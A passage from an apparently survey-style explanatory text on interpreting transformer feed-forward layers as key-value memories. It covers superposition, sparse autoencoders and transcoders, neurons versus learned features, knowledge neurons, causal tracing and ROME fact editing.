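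*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* bears on whether the coefficient in a gated memory must keep growing with the strength of the match, so that a better match retrieves more of the value. It compares SwiGLU with MemGLU, whose gate rises to a peak and then falls, so that beyond a certain point a stronger match opens the gate less. Models with the two designs behaved very similarly during training, so a transformer can learn to work without stronger matches always counting for more. However, suppressing large gate values in SwiGLU models that had already been trained lowered their performance, so those models do depend on strong matches counting for more.

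### Which level each claim belongs to

Saying that a feed-forward layer "is a key-value memory" can mean several things, and the evidence for them is very uneven. If levels belong to claims, as He and colleagues' examples suggest, Marr's scheme can separate them:

| Claim | Level | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The output is a sum of coefficients times values | Implementation | Algebra; also true of untrained layers |
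| This neuron is most active on text about television | Implementation | Good for the strongest responses, poor for the rest |
| The layer detects patterns, then combines many values to shift the scores of words | Algorithmic | Consistent with the readings of keys and values; few interventions |
| Each value stands for what tends to follow its key's pattern, which is what predicting the next token requires | Computational | At most 3.5% agreement on the next word |

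The bottom row is the strongest claim because it would explain why a memory has the value it does. If it were true, we could work out a value from its key and the statistics of the training text, without looking at the output weights. The evidence suggests that this works for a few memories in the upper layers, but for most memories the task constrains only the weighted sum of the values. In the worked example, training could have raised the score for "base" in one value and lowered it by the same amount in another, and the output would be the same whenever both memories were equally active.

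A mechanist would want evidence that the input affects a neuron and that the same neuron affects the output. Reading a key shows the first, and fixing a coefficient shows that a neuron can do the second, but researchers have mostly done these things to different neurons. Lin and colleagues did both to the same groups. A mechanist would also want to know how the pattern reaches the key. A feed-forward layer processes one position at a time, so a key that responds to television shows depends on attention heads or earlier layers to put that information at the current position. *MemoryLLM* similarly criticizes earlier key-value studies because their keys match internal states whose contents can shift a lot with the context. On the output side, multiplying a value by the final matrix captures only its direct effect on the scores. A value in layer 3 may matter mostly because of what later layers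 do with it, and finding that out requires ablation or patching.

Someone who favours causal abstraction would ask for an algorithm that makes exact predictions. Suppose we describe the first memory in the worked example as a switch that is on when the text is about the military and off otherwise. If we patch the coefficient from another military text, where $x = (4, 0)$, into the original run, this description predicts no change, because the switch is on in both texts. But the coefficient rises from 1 to 4, the scores become (16, 4, 15), and the layer's highest-scoring word changes from "base" to "army". The algorithm therefore has to include how strongly the text matches the pattern, as well as whether it matches.

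An algorithm that used the exact coefficients as its variables would pass every such test on the layer's output, even if the layer's weights were random, because it only restates the layer's equation. The key-value reading explains something about training if we can replace those numbers with descriptions such as "ends in a time range" or "is about television" and still predict the effects of interventions. We could judge the descriptions by how much accuracy we lose in the replacement.

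## Whether neurons or learned features are the units of a feed-forward layer

The key-value reading treats each hidden neuron as one memory, so an explanation based on it is a list of neurons. Such a list helps only if we can describe each neuron briefly, but many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to inputs that seem to have nothing in common. Some researchers therefore think neurons are the wrong units, and train an extra network to find better ones. Others have recently argued that neurons are good enough.

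### Three colours in two numbers

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with three colours that share two numbers. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), so the three point to the corners of a triangle. To find out which colours are present, we compare the two numbers with each direction and turn negative results into zero. If $x$ lists the amounts of the three colours and the columns of $W$ are their directions, the readout is

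$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

where $b$ is a correction that this small example doesn't need.

| Colours present | The two numbers | Readout (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Green | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The readout identifies the right colours when one or two are present but fails when all three are. Superposition therefore works only if few properties occur at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for well-spread directions in $d$ dimensions, this kind of readout can identify any set of active properties up to a size on the order of $\sqrt{d}$.

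If the two numbers are the activations of two neurons, both neurons are polysemantic. The first is 1 for red and −0.5 for green or blue, while the second is 0.87 for green and −0.87 for blue. Each colour still has its own direction, but someone who examined the neurons one at a time would miss these directions.

This shows how superposition could produce polysemantic neurons, but a given neuron might be polysemantic for some other reason. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found features arranged in pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra in small trained networks, but warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), these shapes change with the training objective and the data. The survey also reports that language models store some quantities along curves and some concepts in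 several dimensions, so "one direction per property" doesn't describe every case.

### Two ways to learn new units

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for such directions automatically. It takes the activations $x$ at one place in the network, computes the strengths $f$ of a large number of learned features, and tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

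Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the strengths:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The penalty pushes most strengths to zero on any one input. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths. A "feature" here is one of the extra network's units, together with its direction in $W_{dec}$. It may or may not correspond to a property that the language model uses.

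A sparse autoencoder re-describes activations and gives no account of how the layer computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained *transcoders*, which see the feed-forward layer's input and have to produce its output:

$$TC(x) = W_{dec}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + b_{dec}$$

$$\text{loss} = \|FF(x) - TC(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

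where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The equation for $TC$ has the same form as the original layer's. Each feature has input weights that act as a key and output weights that act as a value, so a transcoder is itself a key-value memory, with more entries and fewer of them active at once. Replacing neurons with transcoder features keeps the key-value reading and changes what the memories are.

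Transcoders also make it easier to trace a computation from layer to layer. The direct contribution of feature $i$ in one layer to feature $j$ in a later one, at the same position, is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the earlier feature's output direction and $e_j$ the later feature's input direction. If $z_i$ is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The connection of 0.5 is the same for every input, so a researcher can work it out from the weights alone. For one feature in GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues used the weights to rank every token by how strongly it would activate the feature directly. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames.

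The team mixed 50 features from a transcoder with 50 from a sparse autoencoder and judged them without knowing which method each came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's. They didn't include the layer's own neurons in this test.

### Attribution graphs and what they leave out

In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to draw *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of how a model reaches its answer to one prompt. They used a *cross-layer* version. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, a cross-layer transcoder reads the input to one feed-forward layer and helps to predict the outputs of all the later ones as well. In outline, the method works as follows:

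1. Train transcoders to imitate the feed-forward layers, and put them in the layers' place.
2. Run the prompt and record which features are active.
3. Hold the attention proportions and the rescaling factors at their values for this prompt, so that one feature's effect on another is a simple product, as in the formula above.
4. Draw an arrow for each effect, and remove features and arrows that contribute little to the answer.

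The transcoders never imitate the layers perfectly. The difference is an error term:

$$FF(x) = TC(x) + \text{error}(x)$$

Suppose a layer raises the score for "Austin" by 5 points and the transcoder's features account for 4 of them. Adding the missing point back as a separate error node makes the graph match the model exactly on this prompt, but nobody can interpret that node. The match may also fail if we intervene. If we suppress an earlier feature, the real layer receives a different input and the error changes too, so a prediction that keeps the error at 1 point will be wrong.

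The error can be large by some measures. A transcoder that Ye and colleagues tested on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B reproduced 64% of the variance in the layer's output. Much of the variance may have little effect on later layers, so we can't conclude that 36% of the explanation is missing. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B's feed-forward layers and trained a linear correction to their output. This left the model's next-token predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although it reproduced the layers' outputs much less accurately. We therefore need to know how much an error term affects the behaviour we want to explain.

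### Splitting the weights themselves

Another approach is to take apart the weights rather than the activations. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed this in 2025, and Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published a revised method later that year. They look for components that add up to the network's own weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input and each as simple as possible. A small matrix shows the idea:

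$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1). The whole matrix maps (1, 1) to (4, 4), as does the left-hand component alone, while the right-hand component maps it to zero. The whole matrix maps (1, −1) to (2, −2), and only the right-hand component contributes. If we instead split the matrix by rows, which amounts to treating neurons as the units, we would need both rows for every input.

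The components add up to the original weights, so the full set avoids the kind of error a transcoder has. But errors can arise when a researcher keeps only the components thought to matter for an input. The two teams tested their methods mainly on small networks whose structure they already knew, so there is much less evidence about how weight decomposition works on large language models.

### Neurons against learned features

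Few studies had systematically compared learned features with the neurons that come with the model, so Ye and colleagues did this in October 2025. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M on SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders. These are some of the results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | All neurons | Ten most active neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Neurons with random weights |
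|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the layer's output reproduced | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| How well a summary predicts activity | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of probes on a few units | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Splitting of a simple concept (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Separating two correlated properties | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.004 |

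The learned features were better at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, but Ye and colleagues found that test highly unstable. Learned features were also easier to summarise, though most of that advantage disappears if the neurons are made sparse too, by counting only the ten most active on each token. The neurons were less likely to spread one simple concept, such as "starts with S", over several units. On most measures, the methods differed less from each other than the results varied between layers and runs.

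Random weights do well at probing, as they did with summaries. An untrained layer scores 0.80, above the ten most active trained neurons. Because training makes so little difference to the score, probing provides little evidence about which units training produced.

People's judgements favoured transcoders a little more. The annotator who had found a pattern in 14 of 50 neurons found one in 27 of 50 transcoder features. Sixteen of those 27 patterns were surface patterns, such as a particular word. The number that captured a broader concept was similar for transcoder features (11) and neurons (8).

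Similar scores could mean that both methods had found the same units, so Ye and colleagues compared the units' output directions. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Of the transcoder's 16,384 features, 66% had a similarity below 0.3 to every neuron, and only 3.2% had one above 0.9. The team couldn't tell whether the transcoder had separated what the neurons mix together or had produced units that the layer doesn't use.

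### Change the dictionary and the features change

Researchers knew early on that transcoders and sparse autoencoders don't find the same features each time, though they should if those features are a model's real units. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger sparse autoencoder it became three features, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text, an effect called *feature splitting*.

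Splitting alone could be harmless, as when a more detailed map shows the districts of a city. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found two further problems. They mainly studied the residual stream of GPT-2, using autoencoders whose *dictionaries* (the full sets of features they learn) ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. First they moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that improved the rebuilt activations had added information, while one that made them worse had duplicated information already there. Many features were new, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

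Larger dictionaries also contain features for combinations of simpler features. Suppose a network stores "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so that a blue square is (1, 1). Two separate features would each have a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single "blue square" feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) would have a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the combined feature, even though that feature adds no information. With three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary might learn nine combinations where a small one learns six simple features.

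Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It described each direction with about four of 2,304 simpler directions. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, German, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E, among others. When GPT-4o-mini was asked to match a feature to the descriptions of its simpler directions, it chose correctly from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the simpler directions reproduced only 55% of the variance in the original ones, so they don't fully account for many features.

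Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features affected the model's predictions less than removing the stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable features also responded more often to word fragments or punctuation.

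Taken together, however, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. A three-dimensional example shows how that can happen. One run might use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might use (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The activation vector (1, 4, 1) then has strengths of 1, 4 and 1 along the first run's directions and 3, 0 and 3 along the second's. No direction in one run has a similarity above 0.67 to any direction in the other, so no two directions count as a match, even though both sets span the same space.

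Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, but they don't claim that it accounts for every unstable feature. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8%. They also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, where stable features largely disappeared but automatic descriptions of the features still scored well. Checking stability can therefore show that a dictionary is meaningless even when its features look interpretable.

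### Neurons in disguise

While learned features were losing some of their appeal, neurons were gaining. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They ranked neurons by estimated importance, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

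$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{preference with the circuit} - \text{preference with nothing kept}}{\text{preference of the full model} - \text{preference with nothing kept}}$$

If the full model scores "are" 5 points higher than "is", the model with every neuron set to its average scores it 1 point higher, and the circuit scores it 4.6 points higher, then the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.9. About 200 neurons were enough for a faithfulness near 1, and setting only those neurons to their averages removed nearly all of the difference between the two words' scores. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

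Arora and colleagues think earlier studies used the wrong baseline. Those studies compared learned features with the individual numbers in the layer's output, but there is no reason to expect each of those numbers to correspond to anything meaningful. Circuits built from these output numbers needed about a hundred times as many units as circuits built from hidden neurons.

The team also repeated one of Anthropic's examples, in which a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions made sense, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made Llama name capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group did not alter its top answer. The "Texas" result is good evidence that some groups of neurons have the roles their labels suggest. It doesn't show that the other 234 neurons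 are as easy to describe.

Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest why neurons and learned features can give similar circuits. When a gated neuron with input weights $g$ and $u$ is strongly active, its coefficient is roughly

$$(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[((g+u)\cdot x)^2 - ((g-u)\cdot x)^2\big]$$

so it is strongly positive for inputs along $g + u$ and strongly negative for inputs along $g - u$. They therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. In 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they looked for features whose input and output directions both closely matched one of these units. Such *neuron features* typically accounted for about half of all feature activity in late layers, and for very little in early ones.

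Ye and colleagues found 3.2%, but they counted differently. They used a stricter threshold and counted entries in the dictionary for a middle layer, while Shabalin and Piotrowski used thresholds of 0.6 or 0.7 and counted activity. Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries but are active over ten times as often as other features.

The neuron features also matter more to how the layer works. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small changes in the input would affect the real layer and the transcoder. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, and all its other features together scored about 0.05. So the other features may help reproduce the layer's output without capturing how it responds to its input. Even 0.3 is low, though, and the comparison covered only small changes.

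When transcoders were retrained from new starting points, most recurring features were again neuron features, at least in smaller dictionaries. In a dictionary with about a million features, only 22,000 recurred in the other run, close to the 20,480 units you get by counting the layer's neurons twice. But roughly 11,500 of the 22,000 did not match any single neuron, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer.

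The starting point also affects how many features resemble neurons. When the researchers started a transcoder's features at the neurons' directions, 92% ended up fairly close to a neuron, compared with 11% from a random start, and the training error was no higher. Evidently, quite different sets of units can satisfy the training objective.

Learned features still have clear advantages over neurons in some respects. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The example that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the example that most strongly activated the best neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but harder to interpret across their whole range of activations. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word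 for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in layer 22, while the transcoder had cleaner features for red that combined two to four neurons.

### What would make one set of units privileged

People who explain a network by its basic operations want a short list of units that recur across tasks. A dictionary of learned features that keeps adding combinations such as "blue square" does not give them one. A fixed list of neurons does so only if the neurons have functions that can be described, and the neurons for "red" have several functions.

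For a mechanist, a transcoder feature is part of a substitute for the feed-forward layer. It becomes evidence about the layer itself only when someone finds what plays the feature's role there. That could be a single neuron, which is why neuron features are attractive, but it could also be a group of neurons or a direction that later layers read.

Causal abstraction treats a dictionary as a proposed map from activations to variables. The test is whether the map predicts what happens when a researcher changes those variables in the original model, with the real feed-forward layers in place. More than one dictionary could pass this test. A pluralist would expect that, and might use the single base64 feature to detect encoded text and the three narrower features to study how the model handles digits. Either choice could be accurate, but a unit that exists only in the transcoder would be a poor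 choice for either purpose.

The three neurons for "red" would be a good test case for whether single neurons are the right units to study, a question that Hu and colleagues want researchers to leave open. A researcher could redistribute activity among the neurons while keeping the strength of the learned "red" feature constant. If the translation and the model's other answers stayed the same, the feature would be the better unit, because the division of activity among the neurons would make no further difference. If they changed, the feature would be missing something that later layers use. The researcher could then hold one neuron constant and vary the feature through the other two, to see whether that neuron has its own effect.

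One such result would settle the question only for "red" in one layer. To count as privileged, a set of units would have to do better in such comparisons across many behaviours, on inputs not used to choose it, and by a wide margin over units from a network with random weights. The same units should also reappear when someone retrains the language model. Gerasimov and colleagues, and Shabalin and Piotrowski, retrained only the dictionaries. That test favours neurons, because training a new dictionary doesn't change the model's neurons. If the language model were retrained from different random weights, a group of neurons might do what a single neuron did before, and a learned direction might be more reproducible.

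## Whether facts are stored in feed-forward layers

The choice between neurons and learned features is hardest where a layer has to hold many unrelated items, and facts are the usual example. A model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" must have that connection somewhere in its weights. Researchers have looked for such connections mainly in feed-forward layers, and have found that altering some components there changes the answer. They disagree about whether finding such a component explains how the model produces the fact. A component can matter without holding the fact, and even researchers who have found the right component may be unable to say how the model gets from the question to the answer.

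### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for neurons that express particular facts. They used BERT, a model that fills in blanks, and gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They then scored every hidden neuron in its 12 feed-forward layers at the position of the blank:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

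Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ is the probability of "Dublin". In practice the method raises the neuron from zero to its normal activation in 20 steps and adds up the effects on the probability. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. They then dropped any neuron that was missing from the results for most rewordings of the fact, since it might respond to grammar or to a particular word.

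The search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact across 27,738 facts, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being active had almost no effect.

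The 29% is not fully independent evidence, because the team selected neurons whose individual removal lowers the probability of the answer, then found that removing them together also lowers it. When only one neuron changes, the integral used to select neurons equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the amount by which the probability drops when that neuron is silenced. The procedure also partly explains the small number of neurons, because the researchers adjusted a cut-off for each relation until the average lay between two and five.

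Their test on new text is better evidence. They collected sentences from the web that named both the subject and the answer, hid the answer, and compared the neurons' activation on these with their activation on sentences that named only the subject. The average was 0.485 on the first group and 0.019 on the second. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on sentences that called Dublin the capital and largest city, and much less active on one that praised it as a destination. The neurons evidently respond to something besides the name "Ireland", though perhaps only to nearby words such as "capital".

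### Tracing a fact, then rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, which writes text from left to right and has 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of patching with three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
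3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation, and see how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

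Meng and colleagues also froze the feed-forward layers at their noisy values while restoring earlier states. The restored states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so these states must normally act through the feed-forward layers above them. The team proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model take in the subject and return properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

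To test this, they inserted false facts with a method called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. ROME changes only $W$, the second weight matrix of one feed-forward layer. It also uses a different key from the one in the neuron-by-neuron reading, where each neuron's input weights are a key. In ROME, a key is the whole pattern of activations across the layer's hidden neurons. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

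1. *Find the key.* Run the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the hidden activations at the last token of the name. This gives $k_*$.
2. *Compute a new value.* Search for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark doesn't turn into something else.
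3. *Link them.* Change $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ records which activation patterns are common in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix is *rank-one*, meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. It shifts the layer's output along one direction, by an amount that depends on how closely the current key matches $k_*$.

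Suppose the keys have two numbers, the layer's output is a score for "Seattle" and a score for "Paris", and $C$ is the identity matrix. The key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), and we want it to produce (0, 1):

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Landmark's key | Scores before (Seattle, Paris) | Scores after |
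|---|---|---|
| Space Needle, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Unrelated key, (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Similar key, (0.6, 0.8) | (1.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Very similar key, (0.8, 0.6) | (1.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The edit works, but it also moves the last landmark to Paris. How far an edit spreads depends on how much the keys overlap.

Meng and colleagues tested for this with CounterFact, a collection of false statements. They counted how often the new answer became more likely than the old one, how often this held when the question was reworded, and how often similar subjects kept their true answers. These are the results for 7,500 statements in GPT-2 XL:

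| Method | New answer wins | New answer wins after rewording | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary training on one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine and worked with the physician Joseph Lister. The edit spread plausibly to related text about Curie, although the model made up the details, and it did not affect the physicist Robert Millikan.

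These results show that later layers can use a fact written at this position. They are weaker evidence of where training had put the original fact. The formula makes $\hat{W}k_*$ equal $v_*$ for any starting matrix, even a random one, and the search chooses a $v_*$ that produces the desired answer. The method also doesn't need a feed-forward layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to linear operations in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

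Facts that ROME inserts are also unusually easy to locate. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of the change to identify the edited layer. A fact learned over many training steps may not leave such a compact trace.

### Editing a fact where it isn't

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, it compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well ROME rewrote the fact at the same layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and close to zero at most layers.

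They also asked how much of the variation in ROME's success they could predict:

| Known in advance | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edits | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to layers 4 to 9 worked anyway.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got much the same result with other measures of success and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The highest figure came from a rather artificial task that copied the design of tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite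 noise on the subject.

Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They think tracing shows where information about the fact passes through the network, while editing shows where an experimenter can change the answer. These places can differ because each layer adds to the residual stream. If five late layers each add 1 point to the score for "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 that leads to 8 more points for "Paris" will change the answer to "Paris", even if layer 6 held nothing about Seattle.

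Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. If so, edits should work in several layers regardless of where training stored the fact, so a successful edit can't confirm that the original fact was in the edited layer. Meng and colleagues had treated successful edits as evidence of where facts are stored because, on average, their edits generalised best in the middle layers where tracing effects were large. Hase and colleagues found that this agreement between averages doesn't hold for individual facts.

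### Changing a sentence without changing a belief

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, doubt that the neurons Dai and colleagues' method locates hold knowledge. They applied the method to grammar and found neurons for it just as easily. In BERT, one neuron stood out for "these" and "those", and another for "this" and "that". Silencing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely.

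It had the same effect on "scattered", which appears more often with plural nouns, although "scattered rioting" is also grammatical. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Silencing these neurons changed which word BERT preferred in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which edits based on knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

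ROME nearly always changed the targeted answer, but the change often did not carry over to other ways of expressing the same fact. After an edit meant to make the model name Rome as Canada's capital, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still wrote that Ottawa was the capital of Canada and that Rome was the capital of Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

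Editing a fact also often fails to change the model's answers about its consequences. If someone changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also say that he studied in Boston rather than Dublin. The editing methods that Yao and colleagues tested succeeded on about 50% of such questions, compared with about 90% of simple rewordings.

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns", which affect how likely certain words are in certain contexts, and that these patterns aren't knowledge. The grammar result shows that finding a few influential neurons isn't a sign of factual knowledge in particular. It doesn't establish their conclusion on its own, since one memory could hold both facts and habits of grammar.

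The failures in the reverse direction have another explanation. Meng and colleagues had already said that a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, so changing both takes two edits. Similarly, changing the number next to a name in a phone book doesn't change a second book sorted by number, but the first book still contains the entry. The failures are much better evidence that an edit to one entry doesn't change what the whole model treats as true than that the entry is missing. By contrast, a person who came to believe that Canada's capital was Rome would stop saying that it was Ottawa.

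Niu and colleagues also reject Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding a mechanism may not help us change a model's behaviour. They think the editing methods, which change only feed-forward layers, rely on too little of the mechanism. When they repeated causal tracing on grammar, they didn't find the neat division between feed-forward layers in the middle and attention near the end, and it was also missing for many facts.

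### Recall in several steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the answer reaches the end of the prompt. For each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. One was "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

The researchers blocked the last position from attending to other positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect occurred in later layers. So the last position receives information from the relation words before it receives most of what it needs from the subject.

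Meanwhile, the subject's own vector had changed a great deal. Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to turn this vector into a ranking of words. At the last token of the name, close to half of the top 50 words eventually came from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark" for "Iron Man". Cancelling the outputs of early feed-forward layers at that position cut the share of such words by about 88%, while cancelling attention there cut it by less than 30%.

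To find the component that picks out the answer, they looked at what each layer adds at the last position. In 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 XL added a vector whose top-ranked word was the answer. Feed-forward layers did so in 31.3%. When attention did it, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention wasn't just copying the top word. The team describes three steps:

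1. Early feed-forward layers add many associations to the vector at the subject's last token.
2. Attention carries the relation to the last position.
3. Later attention heads use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector.

On this account, the feed-forward layers supply material about the subject before the model has combined it with the question, which is a narrower role than "storing the answer". Some of it is wrong, or at least not about the subject. The top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

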